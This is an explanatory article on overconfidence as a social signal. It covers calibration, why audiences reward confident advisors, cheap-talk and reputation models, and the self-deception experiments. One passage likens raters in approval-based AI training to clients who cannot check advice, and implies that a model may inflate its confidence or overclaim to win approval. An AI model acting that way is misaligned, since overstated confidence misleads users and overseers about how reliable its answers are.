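# Overconfidence as a Social Signal, and Audiences That Reward Confident Advisors

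## What overconfidence is and how an audience can reward it

Overconfidence is having or expressing more confidence in one's own ability, performance or knowledge than the facts support. Moore and Healy note in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008) that researchers have used it to explain wars, strikes, lawsuits, failed businesses and stock market bubbles. Much of the research treats it as an individual's error, but other studies examine the audience. Clients, voters and jurors have to decide whom to trust, often with no way of checking. If they favour whoever sounds most certain, people can win their trust by sounding more certain than they should.

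Suppose two financial advisors each forecast whether twenty shares will rise or fall, and each is right about twelve. The first says she is 90% sure of every forecast, while the second says he is 60% sure. The client hires the first advisor, even though only the second advisor's stated confidence matched his accuracy.

Two psychologists, Paul Price and Eric Stone, had college students read two fictional advisors' forecasts for 24 fictional stocks. Both advisors were right about the same number of stocks, but two thirds of the students said they would rather hire the overconfident one, according to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001). Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, reported the same preference in three experiments. The students also thought the more confident advisor knew more,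 and in the third experiment her confidence affected how many correct forecasts they thought she had made. Price and Stone use the term *confidence heuristic* for an audience's habit of treating a speaker's confidence as a sign of competence or accuracy. However, Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that people inclined to reflective thinking rated moderately confident advisors as more expert than highly confident ones.

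### Three kinds of error

Moore and Healy separated three errors that researchers had all called overconfidence. *Overestimation* is thinking you did better than you did, or can do more than you can. For example, a student might believe he got five questions right on a ten-question quiz when he got three. *Overplacement* is ranking yourself too high relative to other people, like a student who thinks her score was the best in the class when half the class beat her. *Overprecision* is being too sure that an answer or estimate is right. The usual test asks people for a range, say for the length of the Nile, that they are 90% sure contains the true figure. People give ranges so narrow that fewer than half contain it.

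The three forms of overconfidence do not always occur together when measured in the same people, which suggests that they are not simply symptoms of one inflated self-image. Moore and Healy gave 82 people eighteen ten-question trivia quizzes, some easy, some medium and some hard. After each quiz, before seeing the answers, participants estimated their own score and that of a randomly chosen earlier participant. Their pay for these estimates followed a *proper scoring rule*, under which they earned the most, on average, by reporting the probabilities they believed.

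On easy quizzes, people scored 8.86 on average and guessed they had scored 8.64, slightly underestimating themselves, but they placed themselves about half a point too high relative to the other person. On hard quizzes, they scored 0.71 and guessed 1.50, overestimating themselves, but they placed themselves 1.36 points too low.

Moore and Healy's explanation does not depend on vanity. People have incomplete information about their own performance and worse information about everyone else's, so they fill the gaps with what they expected beforehand. Suppose a woman expects a score of 5 on a quiz that turns out to be easy, and everyone scores 9. She might guess 8 for herself and 7 for a stranger. Both guesses are too low, but she thinks she beat the stranger. If the quiz is hard and everyone scores 1, by the same reasoning she might guess 2 for herself and 3 for the stranger, and think she lost.

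Overprecision, by contrast, appeared at every level of difficulty. People were 90.5% confident in their ranges, but the ranges contained the true score 73.1% of the time. Moore and Healy say their theory does little to explain why. Confidence was still informative, because people who gave wider ranges for their own score tended to miss by more (a correlation of 0.54), so it is reasonable for an audience to give confidence some weight.

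An advisor who says she is 90% sure of each of her calls on twenty shares, and gets twelve right, is overprecise about each call and overestimates her hit rate. Researchers who ask for confidence one item at a time cannot tell these two errors apart.

### Calibration

*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the rate of being right. When a calibrated speaker states 70% confidence, they are right about 70% of the time. Judging calibration almost always takes more than one claim, because even a calibrated speaker is wrong about 30% of the time at that level of confidence.

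In *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?*, Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2013) gave 74 undergraduates a five-question practice quiz, asked them to state their chance of finishing in the top half on a longer quiz, and then gave them the longer quiz. The table covers the 67 who got at least three practice questions right.

| Practice questions right | Students | Average stated chance of finishing in the top half | Share who finished there |
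|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14 | 68% | 36% |
| 4 | 22 | 69% | 41% |
| 5 | 31 | 71% | 71% |

The students with perfect practice scores were well calibrated as a group. The others had roughly a 40% chance but spoke as if they had the same 70% chance as the perfect scorers. Across all 67 claims, the average stated chance was about 70%, and about 54% of the claims came true.

Calibration is different from knowledge. An advisor who says "60%" about every share, and is right about 60% of them, is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell a client which shares are the better bets. A more knowledgeable advisor could honestly say "90%" about some of them, and the client should prefer that advisor. But when the advice is given, a justified "90%" sounds the same as an overconfident one.

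### Belief, statement, manner and the finished job

People call a speaker overconfident on the strength of several different things, and evidence about one of them may not carry over to another.

A speaker's private belief is roughly what they would bet on if nobody were watching. The probability they state can differ from it, even in a laboratory that pays for honesty. In one common method, people state their chance of succeeding at a task, and the experimenter then draws a number at random. If the stated chance is higher than the number, the prize depends on the task; otherwise it depends on a lottery with the drawn odds. Someone who cares only about the money should state their true belief. But people like a prize to depend on their own performance, and stating a higher chance makes that more likely. Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli (2022), in *Belief Elicitation When More than Money Matters*,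 estimated that people using this method report beliefs 18% higher than the ones they hold, and that motives other than money account for 68% of what would normally be counted as overconfidence. Participants had no client to persuade, and the gap between what they believed and what they stated came from a preference for control.

People convey confidence through posture and volume, and by speaking first and interrupting. Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, ask whether a loud voice means that the speaker is 60%, 70% or 95% sure. Nobody can tell, so nobody can measure how well the voice matches the speaker's accuracy. A speaker who turns out to be wrong can then deny having been certain, which Tenney and colleagues call plausible deniability. This deniability has limits, because someone who nods hard in answer to a pointed question has committed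 to an answer.

An advisor's manner and stated probability also have different effects when the advisor expresses uncertainty. In eleven studies with 4,806 participants, Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, found that people rated advisors lower for saying they were "not sure", but not for giving a numerical probability or a range of outcomes. When participants had to choose between two advisors, they more often picked the one whose advice was uncertain over the one whose advice was certain. This seems slightly at odds with the two thirds who hired the overconfident advisor. Both results can hold because Price and Stone compared extreme probabilities with moderate ones, while Gaertig and Simmons compared uncertain advice with complete certainty, so clients may accept probabilities and still prefer more extreme ones.

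A speaker can also express confidence by claiming that a piece of work is finished. An electrician can say "the wiring is done and it works" without giving a percentage or raising her voice. The customer can check whether the claim is true, though perhaps only by opening a wall. To *overclaim* is to report more work, success or certainty than the evidence available to the speaker supports. An electrician who says the wiring works without ever having switched the power on has overclaimed, even if the lights do come on.

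### Why most people can rate themselves above the median

The best-known evidence for overconfidence comes from surveys in which people rank themselves. In a study of drivers by the psychologist Ola Svenson, 77% of the Swedish participants thought they drove more safely than the median driver. Only half of the participants could have been safer than the median, so many of them seem to have overestimated how safely they drove.

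Benoît and Dubra (2011), in *Apparent Overconfidence*, argued that this inference fails. They have a simple example. Suppose a third of drivers are poor, a third middling and a third good, and that their chances of causing an accident in a given year are 4/5, 2/5 and 0. Everyone knows these figures, but nobody knows which group they belong to. After a year, all of the good drivers, 3/5 of the middling ones and 1/5 of the poor ones have a clean record, which comes to 3/5 of all drivers. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives a driver with a clean record this chance of being good:

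P(good | no accident) = (1/3 × 1) / (1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 3/5 + 1/3 × 1/5) = 5/9

A driver with a clean record has a 1/3 chance of being middling and a 1/9 chance of being poor, so she should rate herself above average. Drivers with clean records make up 60% of the population, and none of them is making a mistake by rating themselves this way. The 40% who had an accident should assign a 2/3 chance to being poor and a 1/3 chance to being middling. The average of all the drivers' beliefs then matches the true distribution, in which a third of drivers are good, a third middling and a third poor.

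The survey is flawed because it records the rank people give themselves but not how strongly they believe it. The meaning of the rank may also be unclear. Benoît and colleagues imagine a man who has never taken an IQ test and has to guess his score. He gives 80 and 110 a 45% chance each, and 115 the remaining 10%. He is more likely than not to be above the median of 100, but his expected score is 97, so he could reasonably place himself either above or below the median.

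People may still be overconfident. Benoît and Dubra (2007) say so in *Overconfidence?*, an early version of the argument, and claim only that we can't tell from this kind of data.

So what would settle it? A study has to record how probable people think it is that they rank in some top group, and preferably also where they end up. Benoît and colleagues set out three tests:

- If a fraction *x* of people give themselves at least a chance *q* of being in the top fraction *y*, then *q* × *x* must not exceed *y*. At most 60% of people, for instance, can rationally believe they have an even chance or better of being in the top 30%.
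- Among those who give themselves at least a chance *q*, at least a fraction *q* should actually get there.
- If everyone states a probability of being in the top half, the average must be 50%.

In Svenson's survey, 82.5% of the American participants placed themselves in the top 30% for driving skill. If each of them meant "I have at least an even chance of being in the top 30%", they fail the first test, because at least half of them, or about 41% of the American sample, should then be in the top 30%. The survey did not ask what they meant, so we can't tell whether they fail it.

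Benoît and colleagues then ran the tests on easy quizzes, where the better-than-average effect is strongest. In one experiment, 129 people could bet on finishing in the top 30% to win $10, or take a draw with a 50% chance of the same prize. About 52% bet on themselves, which is under the 60% limit and so does not show overconfidence. But only 33% of those who bet on themselves finished in the top 30%, when at least half should have, and a rational population would produce a shortfall that large less than 1% of the time. An earlier draft, *A Proper Test of Overconfidence* (Benoît, Dubra and Moore, 2008), found no overconfidence in what appear to be the same 129 people because it did not check their bets against their actual ranks. In the second experiment, the 74 undergraduates from the calibration table put their chance of reaching the top half at 67.2% on average.

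That looks like true overplacement, though its size is doubtful. The second experiment used the lottery method that gives people a reason to overstate their chances. If the 68% estimate from the 2022 work also applied here, the 17 excess points would shrink to five or six. The bets in the first experiment have a similar weakness, because some people prefer betting on themselves to drawing a poker chip from a bag. Some real overplacement on easy tasks probably remains after accounting for these problems, but much less than the driving surveys seem to show.

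### Two questions about audiences and speakers

To test whether audiences reward unjustified confidence, an experimenter has to vary an advisor's confidence while holding accuracy fixed, since it is sensible for a client to pay more for an advisor who is both surer and more often right. To test whether speakers inflate their confidence in response, the experimenter has to vary the reward for persuading while holding the speaker's knowledge fixed. Radzevick and Moore (2011), in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, studied both questions in experiments where advisors tried to sell their advice. Overconfidence helped them sell it, and competition between advisors made them more overconfident. Both questions matter for AI models because approval-based training rewards a model for outputs that human raters, or a system imitating them, judge to be good, and a rater who cannot check an answer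 is in much the same position as the client.

Audiences can reward confidence without leading advisors to inflate it, because clients who like confidence could simply hire advisors who were already overconfident. How far this selection can go depends on whether overconfidence is a stable trait, and researchers disagree about that. Li, Hale and Moore (2025), in *Is overconfidence an individual difference?*, tested people across several tasks and at different times and found only mixed evidence of consistency. Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2026), in *Individual differences in overconfidence*, found that overestimation, overplacement and overprecision share a common core that stays stable over time. If Lawson and colleagues are right, an experiment that shows audiences hiring the overconfident advisor doesn't establish whether she raised her confidence to please them.

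## Theories of why confidence persuades and why speakers believe themselves

It often makes sense to follow whoever sounds surest. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of two friends, Ava and Ben, choosing between a Thai restaurant and a pasta restaurant. Ava's sister has eaten at both and much preferred the Thai one, while Ben knows nothing about either. Ava will probably argue for the Thai restaurant with more conviction, and Ben is wise to agree even if she never mentions her sister.

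In 1995, J. P. Thomas and R. G. McFadyen set out a theory they called the confidence heuristic. They assumed that people express confidence in proportion to the strength of what they know, and that listeners find confident statements more persuasive. They showed mathematically that if both assumptions hold, two people who want the same outcome will reliably settle on the option that is best for both. Price and Stone later used the same name without knowing about the 1995 paper.

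Suppose exactly one of the restaurants is good, and at the outset it could equally well be either. Ava is 85% sure it is the Thai one and Ben is 55% sure it is the other. If both are calibrated and got their information independently, the chance that Ava is right is

(0.85 × 0.45) / (0.85 × 0.45 + 0.15 × 0.55) ≈ 82%

So Ben should defer to Ava, even if he doesn't know where her confidence came from. Deferring to confidence is most useful when reasons are hard to put into words, such as when two people disagree about whether a face looks familiar.

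Pulford and colleagues tested the theory with 56 students in pairs. Both members of a pair saw the same nine photographs of suspects, and each had a computer-generated likeness of the culprit, which they could describe but not show. One likeness was good and the other didn't closely resemble anyone. In a pilot study, people working alone with the poor likenesses had picked the culprit 7% of the time. After talking, both members of the pair picked the culprit on about 61% of trials. In two further experiments, pairs compared the sizes of simple shapes. They made the best joint choice about 85% of the time and did about as well by instant message as face to face.

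The person with the better evidence usually suggested an answer first (on 73% of trials in the last experiment). But people can speak first whatever their evidence, and even those with weak evidence persuaded their partners more often if they tended to do so (a correlation of 0.43). Nobody in these experiments had a reason to feign confidence, because both partners earned more when they agreed on the right answer. Pulford and colleagues contrast this with a used-car dealer who promises that a car has five good years left. The dealer probably knows more than the customer, but he wants the sale whether or not the car is any good.

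### When claims cost nothing

Economists use the term *cheap talk* for statements a speaker can make without giving anything up. Suppose that half the advisors in a town are right 80% of the time and the other half 60% of the time. Each advisor knows which kind she is, but clients can't tell and never find out who was right. If clients believe what advisors say and pay more for the better ones, every 60% advisor will say "80%". All the advisors then make the same claim, so a sensible client learns nothing from it and still expects an advisor to be right 70% of the time on average.

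An advisor who admitted to 60% would lose business, so they all claim 80%. The advisors who really are at 80% lose too, because their claim no longer sets them apart. If advisors could claim any figure, they would all claim the highest one that clients might believe. In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) make the more general argument that if audiences believed experts' reports of their own ability, every expert would claim the highest ability possible.

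Clients who are used to inflated claims will assume that a calibrated new advisor who says "70%" is really less sure than that. She has to exaggerate to be understood correctly. Inflated claims can therefore persist even when clients see through them and nobody profits from them on average.

Fully rational clients would ignore claims that any advisor can make without consequence and choose on some other basis. Real clients may not, perhaps because following confident friends and colleagues serves them well and they extend the habit to people who are selling something.

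### Why caring about accuracy doesn't guarantee honesty

Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that an expert who wants to look accurate usually won't report exactly what she knows, even when clients can wait and see who was right.

In their model, an expert gets private information about a future event, such as whether a share will rise, and makes a report. An evaluator later sees what happened and judges how good the expert's information is. The expert cares only about this judgement. She owns no shares and gets no commission, so she has no ordinary conflict of interest.

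Suppose everybody knows that a share has an 80% chance of rising. The expert's private research points the right way 70% of the time, and this time it points to a fall. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a rise is now

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 63%

A rise is still more likely than a fall, so if the evaluator assumes that she reports what her research showed, she will look best, on average, by saying that it pointed to a rise. He never hears the one thing she knew that the public didn't, and once he understands her incentive, he learns nothing from her report. With research of this quality, honest reporting is possible only when public information puts the chance of a rise between 30% and 70%.

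This example allows only two possible findings. Ottaviani and Sørensen proved that when private information can take any value along a scale, experts report it fully honestly only in special cases. The direction of the distortion depends on what experts know about their own ability. In the main examples, an expert who doesn't know how good she is shifts her report towards what everyone already expects, because an extreme report looks as if it came from bad information.

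An expert who does know her own ability may be tempted to exaggerate instead. Suppose analysts expect a company to earn $10 a share, and two forecasters each find evidence pointing to $14. The first knows her evidence is only as reliable as the public forecast, so her best estimate is $12. The second has evidence three times as reliable, so his is $13. Better forecasters tend to move further from the consensus, so an audience that takes forecasts as honest best estimates will read a bold forecast as a sign of ability. The first forecaster can therefore improve her reputation by going above $12. Ottaviani and Sørensen proved that this incentive exists when errors are normally distributed.

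Here the speaker exaggerates a forecast rather than a stated probability. But when public information gives an event even odds, the two kinds of exaggeration are the same, because the bolder forecast is the more confident one.

A rational audience allows for this and isn't fooled on average, but information is still lost because experts can convey only something coarse, such as "above expectations" or "below expectations". Ottaviani and Sørensen also found that competition between experts makes no difference, as long as their information is independent and the rewards don't all go to the expert with the best reputation. When clients hire a single advisor, rewards are distributed in roughly that way, so the result doesn't conflict with Radzevick and Moore's finding that competition made advisors more overconfident.

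### How large a penalty has to be

Ottaviani and Sørensen note that payments tied to an expert's reports could restore honesty. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how the size of the payment matters, though it leaves out the audience's reasoning about the advisor's motives.

An advisor believes that her forecast has a probability *p* of being right, and she states a probability *r*. Clients like confidence, so she gains approval worth *A* × *r*. With probability *q*, somebody checks the forecast and charges her *B* times the squared error. If the forecast was right, the error is 1 − *r*; if it was wrong, the error is *r*. Her expected payoff is

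*U*(*r*) = *Ar* − *qB*[*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*²]

To find the best statement, differentiate with respect to *r* and set the result to zero:

*A* − 2*qB*(*r* − *p*) = 0

*r* = *p* + *A*/(2*qB*)

When clients reward confidence, the advisor states her true belief *p* plus *A*/(2*qB*), or 1 if the sum is greater than 1. When *A* is zero, her best statement is *r* = *p*, so the penalty on its own is a proper scoring rule.

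Take *p* = 0.6, *A* = 100 and *B* = 500. Compared with stating 0.6, her best statement has these effects:

| Chance of a check | Best statement | Extra approval | Extra expected penalty | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.7 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 50% | 0.8 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 25% | 1.0 | 40 | 20 | 20 |

The advisor exaggerates her confidence even when somebody checks every forecast. Small exaggerations incur very small squared penalties, while approval rises steadily from the first percentage point, so some degree of exaggeration always gains her more than she loses.

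Checks can be rare if the penalties are heavy enough, since only the product *qB* matters. If somebody checks a quarter of forecasts, *B* would have to be 4,000 to limit the exaggeration to five percentage points. In real markets, the penalties can be lawsuits and lost licences.

Below the 100% cap, every advisor exaggerates by the same amount, so a client who knew *A*, *q* and *B* could subtract it and recover the advisor's actual confidence. But at the cap, the client can't do this. If a quarter of forecasts are checked, an advisor who is 60% sure and one who is 95% sure both say "100%", and the client can't tell them apart.

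In the model, the chance of a check doesn't depend on whether the client hires the advisor, but in practice clients often see results only for advice they took. A bolder claim would then bring more checks as well as more approval, making exaggeration less attractive than the formula implies at any given rate of checking. The model also has approval rising in a straight line with stated confidence, which wasn't true of the reflective people in Palmeira and Heath's study.

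### Believing the exaggeration

The advisor in this model knows that the true figure is 60% and says something else. Robert Trivers, an evolutionary biologist, argued that this kind of lying has a cost of its own, which people can avoid by believing what they say. He first put the idea into a single sentence of his 1976 foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*. He and the psychologist William von Hippel developed it much later: von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, argue that people deceive themselves because it makes them better at deceiving others. *Strategic self-deception* about ability means coming to believe a flattering falsehood about oneself because the belief helps to persuade others. The argument goes like this:

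1. People gain allies, mates and resources by convincing others that they are more capable than they are.
2. Their audiences lose by being taken in, so natural selection favours people who can spot a lie.
3. Liars give themselves away through their manner, because they have to keep the truth in mind while acting out something else.
4. Someone who sincerely believes the exaggeration has nothing to hide and doesn't show these signs.
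5. Natural selection therefore favours some tendency to believe flattering falsehoods about oneself.

Most of the detail about step 3 comes from Trivers's book *Deceit and Self-Deception* (2011), which puts most weight on mental effort. A liar has to suppress the truth, invent something plausible that doesn't contradict what the listener knows, and remember it afterwards. Under this load people tend to blink less, fidget less and pause longer. Trying to control one's behaviour also raises the pitch of the voice. Trivers describes asking the name of a young man who turned up at his property in Jamaica. The man, whose real name was Omar Clarke, said "Steve" but had to think before giving "Jones" as his surname.

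Trivers thinks nervousness is a poor clue, since innocent people also get nervous when somebody suspects them, and practised liars learn to hide it.

He expects confidence to be especially prone to self-deception because it is an internal state. It is much easier to exaggerate than body size, which a rival can roughly judge even when an animal puffs itself up. An animal that believes it will win is probably more likely to make its rival back down than one that knows it is bluffing, and this requires no language. Human speakers can exaggerate about far more, including events the listener never saw.

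Von Hippel and Trivers add two other advantages. A sincere speaker avoids the effort of lying, and people may punish her less if her claim turns out to be false. In the penalty model, *B* would then be lower for honest mistakes than for lies. After her 90% forecasts fail, an advisor who believed them can say so convincingly because it is true.

Believing a falsehood also has drawbacks that telling one doesn't. An advisor who knows that her 90% is sales talk can keep her own savings in an index fund, while one who believes it may put hers into the shares she recommends. So there should be a limit to how far people deceive themselves. As support, Trivers cites an experiment that blended photographs of people's faces with attractive or unattractive ones. When people saw a range of versions, they tended to pick the one made 20% more attractive as the best likeness of themselves. Trivers reasons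 that a 30% improvement would be implausible and a 10% improvement would give up some of the advantage. The result fits his theory, but he could have explained other percentages in a similar way.

The argument is only as strong as its third step, and it's not clear how often liars give themselves away. Trivers reports that Americans think others catch about 20% of their lies and may catch another 20%, which leaves 60% that they believe succeed. He also says that flat denials and well-rehearsed lies can come out faster than the truth, and a consultant's sales pitch is usually well rehearsed. The pairs in Pulford and colleagues' study also conveyed confidence about equally well when they couldn't see or hear each other. If most of the persuasion comes from the words, a liar can type the same words, and believing them would help much less, though long pauses could still give a liar away in a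 text conversation.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as self-deception. Pinker (2011), in *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception*, accepts the argument for cases where there is an audience to fool, but says a self-deceiver must hold both an accurate and an inflated version of the facts, and the part of the mind with the accurate version must control what the other part gets to know. By this definition, a person who has only ever had one, overly generous estimate of his looks is mistaken rather than self-deceived, like a thermostat that reads two degrees too high. Pinker asks whether there is any evidence that the people in the photograph experiment had a more accurate view of themselves stored somewhere. Trivers defines self-deception more loosely, saying that the mind need not store the truth at all if it works quickly enough.

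Mercier (2011), in *Self-deception*, doubts that biased beliefs evolved to deceive anyone. He points out that false beliefs can make a speaker worse at getting a message across and can add to the damage when a lie harms a relationship. He attributes the biases to people's natural tendency to think well of themselves, their habit of looking for reasons that support what they already believe, and their lack of access to their own unconscious minds. On this view, an overconfident advisor might still benefit from her sincerity, but that benefit would not explain her overconfidence.

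### Self-esteem, motivation and plain error

Many psychologists have a simpler explanation, that people think too well of themselves because it feels good or keeps them going. In *Self-deception is adaptive in itself*, Egan (2011) argues that self-deception benefits the individual enough that it could have evolved without any audience. Trivers was once somewhat sympathetic to this view, suggesting in *The Elements of a Scientific Theory of Self-Deception* (2000) that self-deception might help people see earlier setbacks as blessings in disguise. By the time he wrote his book, he thought there was some truth in the feel-good explanation, "but not much", because false beliefs are a harmful way to regulate happiness.

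Pinker objects that if overconfidence served only to get people to act, evolution should have made them bolder without distorting their beliefs. If a venture has a 35% chance of success and is worth trying at those odds, someone who acts only when he thinks the odds are better than 50% will miss out, unless he deludes himself that the chance is 70%. He could get the same benefit by keeping the accurate estimate and acting on anything above 30%. That would be better, because he uses the same belief for other decisions. A man who thinks his restaurant has a 70% chance of surviving will also sign too long a lease and save too little in case it fails.

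An audience changes this, because the restaurant owner can lower his own threshold for taking a risk but not his bank manager's. If the bank manager lends to people who sincerely expect to succeed, and can tell who they are, the owner's false belief can help him get a loan, which a bolder decision rule can't. This is the best reason for preferring the social explanation to the motivational one, although it again depends on the bank manager's ability to detect insincerity. Pinker also accepts that human brains may not be designed optimally, in which case the motivational explanation could be right, but he objects that it would then fit whatever people did.

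People can also misjudge themselves in either direction without any motive, simply for lack of information, as Moore and Healy argued.

The explanations make different predictions about what people privately believe:

| Explanation | Private belief | Effect of having someone to persuade | Effect of paying only for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic self-deception | Too high | Belief and statement both rise | Statement stays too high |
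| Deliberate exaggeration | Can be accurate | Only the statement rises | Statement returns to the belief |
| Self-esteem or motivation | Too high | Belief does not change | Statement stays too high |
| Plain error | Too high or too low | Belief does not change | Error remains until better information arrives |

An advisor whose true chance of being right is 60% may tell clients it is 70%. An experimenter can test whether she believes this by asking her in private and paying her by a proper scoring rule. She will say 60% if she was exaggerating deliberately, but if she has deceived herself she will say 70% and earn less on average. To separate strategic self-deception from the self-esteem explanation, the experimenter also has to compare people who expect to persuade somebody with people who don't.

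The evolutionary theory could still be true if the result were negative, however. Natural selection may have made people somewhat overconfident all the time because they so often have someone to impress. Their beliefs would then stay the same whether or not an audience was waiting, and this experiment couldn't distinguish such overconfidence from the kind produced by a desire to feel good. A positive result would be more informative, because neither self-esteem nor plain error explains why expecting an interview would make people think better of themselves.

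Some people may be neither sincere nor lying. McKay, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, in *Protesting too much* (2011), emphasise that what self-deceivers say often differs from what they think. They propose that such statements are *self-signalling*, in which people treat their own words and actions as evidence about themselves. A man who keeps telling everyone that his business can't fail may be trying to convince himself, and may not have succeeded. He would sound overconfident but bet cautiously, so an experimenter who judged his sincerity only by his bets would mistake him for a liar.

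## Experiments on speakers who have someone to persuade

In *Deception and Self-Deception*, Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019) ran an experiment with 288 people in Munich to test whether the prospect of persuading someone changes what people privately believe about themselves. Participants had ten minutes to solve 15 visual puzzles from an intelligence test. The researchers ranked each participant against three anonymous others. The top two in each group of four earned €2, but nobody learned their rank until the end.

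Half of the participants, the contestants, then learned that they could win €15 by convincing interviewers, face to face, that they had done well. The control group heard nothing about interviews. Everyone then privately stated the chance that they were in the top two of their group. They could win €3 for this answer under the lottery method, in which the prize depends on either the person's own rank or a lottery with random odds. The experimenters stressed in the instructions that no other participant would see the answer.

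Contestants put their chance of being in the top two at 62.0% on average, and the control group put theirs at 57.8%. Exactly half of the participants could be in the top two, so both averages should have been about 50%. The control group's average was 7.8 points too high, and the prospect of an interview added another 4.2.

The evidence for those 4.2 points is thin. The p-value was 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and the result is no longer significant without one member of the control group, who put their chance of being in the top two at only 5%. Schwardmann and van der Weele argue against dropping this observation. The person was right not to expect a place in the top two, and if Trivers is right, such realism should be rarer among people who have someone to persuade. That is a fair reason to keep the observation, but the experiment needs repeating because its result depends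 on one of 288 people.

They repeated the experiment with 400 more people, and this time contestants' stated beliefs averaged 60.8% and the control group's 54.4% (p = 0.006). Across both experiments, the prospect of an interview raised stated beliefs by about six percentage points, or 0.3 standard deviations. The same researchers ran both experiments in the same laboratory, so the second isn't an independent replication, but it makes luck an unlikely explanation.

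The lottery method makes it harder to measure participants' overconfidence. If participants liked betting on themselves enough to overstate their beliefs by 18%, as Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli estimated, the control group in the first experiment really believed their chance was about 49%, and the contestants about 53%. The difference between the groups is more reliable than the averages if both groups were equally keen to bet on themselves, but people preparing for a contest might be keener than usual.

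Errors also cost the participants very little. If every number was equally likely to be drawn, overstating a chance by 12 points reduced the probability of winning by 0.12²/2, or 0.7 percentage points. With a €3 prize, that is an expected loss of about two cents.

At the end of the second experiment, Schwardmann and van der Weele looked for the motive behind the higher beliefs. They found suggestive evidence that participants wanted to be more persuasive, but no evidence that participants were trying to avoid guilt about lying, enjoy pleasant expectations while they waited, or seem consistent to the experimenter.

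### Whether believing it helps

In *Self-Deceived Individuals Are Better at Deceiving Others*, Lamba and Nityananda (2014) found that observers overrated overconfident people and underrated underconfident ones. But good looks or an outgoing manner could make someone both more confident and more impressive, and people may become confident because others already admire them. To isolate the effect of people's beliefs about themselves, an experimenter has to change those beliefs in randomly chosen participants.

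Schwardmann and van der Weele did this with coloured balls. Before the interviews, the computer drew a ball for each contestant. If the contestant was in the top two, it drew from an urn with 15 black balls and 5 red ones; if not, it drew from an urn with 5 black and 15 red. Black was therefore good news, but it was wrong a quarter of the time. A contestant who began at 60% and saw a black ball should have revised her chance to

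(0.6 × 0.75) / (0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25) ≈ 82%

After a red ball, she should have lowered her belief to 33%. Two contestants of the same rank could therefore go into their interviews with very different beliefs purely by luck.

This comparison works only if the ball affects interviewers through the contestant's belief, so contestants must not be able to mention it. The interviews were therefore very short. Each contestant said one scripted sentence, filling in a percentage for their chance of being in the top two. The interviewer then had a few seconds to study the contestant's face and posture before a bell rang. The interviewers, who had previously been the control group, each met four contestants, estimated each one's chance of being in the top two, and could win €10 for accuracy.

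Among contestants of the same rank, those who had seen a black ball got evaluations 5.7 points higher. The ball had moved their private beliefs by about 18 points, so each extra point of belief raised the evaluation by 0.32 points. This estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.57. At the central estimate, the extra four to six points of belief from expecting an interview would raise an evaluation by only one or two points. But the extra overstatement cost contestants only about a cent on average, and they were competing for €15.

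Contestants' private belief also seems to have affected their evaluations beyond the number they said aloud. When Schwardmann and van der Weele held that number fixed, an extra point of private belief still added 0.29 points to the evaluation, while an extra point in the spoken number added 0.28. So if two contestants both said "80%", the one who believed it tended to get the better evaluation. This supports the most doubtful step in von Hippel and Trivers's argument, that listeners can detect insincerity. However, contestants chose what number to say, so the separate effects of words and manner are less certain than the overall effect of the ball.

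If sincerity matters because listeners notice signs of lying, it should matter more when they know what to look for. In a third of the sessions, interviewers took a three-minute tutorial on spotting liars, which covered fidgeting, face-touching, fast breathing and mismatched facial expressions. The researchers found no sign that these interviewers responded to contestants' beliefs, but the interviewers rated contestants who really were in the top two almost 14 points higher than the others. This seems to go against the theory, but by chance very few contestants in these sessions drew a ball of the wrong colour, so the researchers could hardly separate belief from ability. They call the data difficult to interpret, and add that the tutorial taught interviewers to notice lies rather than talent.

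*Good Liars Are Neither 'Dark' Nor Self-Deceptive* (2015) reports a result less favourable to the theory. Participants who were more prone to self-deception were less credible in a game where they tried to deceive others. This correlation suggests that self-deceivers have no general talent for lying, but it doesn't contradict the Munich result, because a general tendency to self-deception is different from believing the particular claim one is making.

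### Choosing the evidence

The contestants in Munich raised their opinion of themselves before they had any feedback, but outside the laboratory people can often choose what feedback to look at. In *Strategically delusional*, Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2019) recruited 600 Americans online to take a 30-question general-knowledge test and then complete two tasks. In the accuracy task, participants estimated their score and rank, and the most accurate earned a bonus. In the persuasion task, they wrote a short essay to convince reviewers that they had done well. Half the participants did the accuracy task first and half did the persuasion task first, and nobody knew about the second task until they had finished the first.

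The people who began with persuasion thought they had got 23.2 questions right, and those who began with accuracy thought 22.5. Their real scores were nearly identical, at 23.8 and 23.9, so both groups underestimated themselves, but the persuaders did so by less. Both groups also overplaced themselves, as Moore and Healy would expect on an easy test, the persuaders by 23 percentage points and the others by 19. Having to persuade someone therefore raised people's opinion of both their scores and their standing relative to others.

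Before their first task, some participants could pick ten questions and find out whether they had answered them correctly. Soldà and colleagues later repeated this part of the experiment with 100 students in a laboratory.

| Setting | First task | Correct on whole test | Correct on the ten chosen questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online | Accuracy | 79% | 67% |
| Online | Persuasion | 80% | 80% |
| Laboratory | Accuracy | 67% | 62% |
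| Laboratory | Persuasion | 63% | 75% |

Both in the laboratory and online, persuaders chose questions that gave them more flattering results than people who wanted to be accurate, by about 12 percentage points. Only the laboratory persuaders got an inflated picture of how they had done. Online, the persuaders' ten questions were representative of their whole test, and the gap arose because people who wanted to be accurate more often checked questions they had got wrong, presumably the ones they were unsure about.

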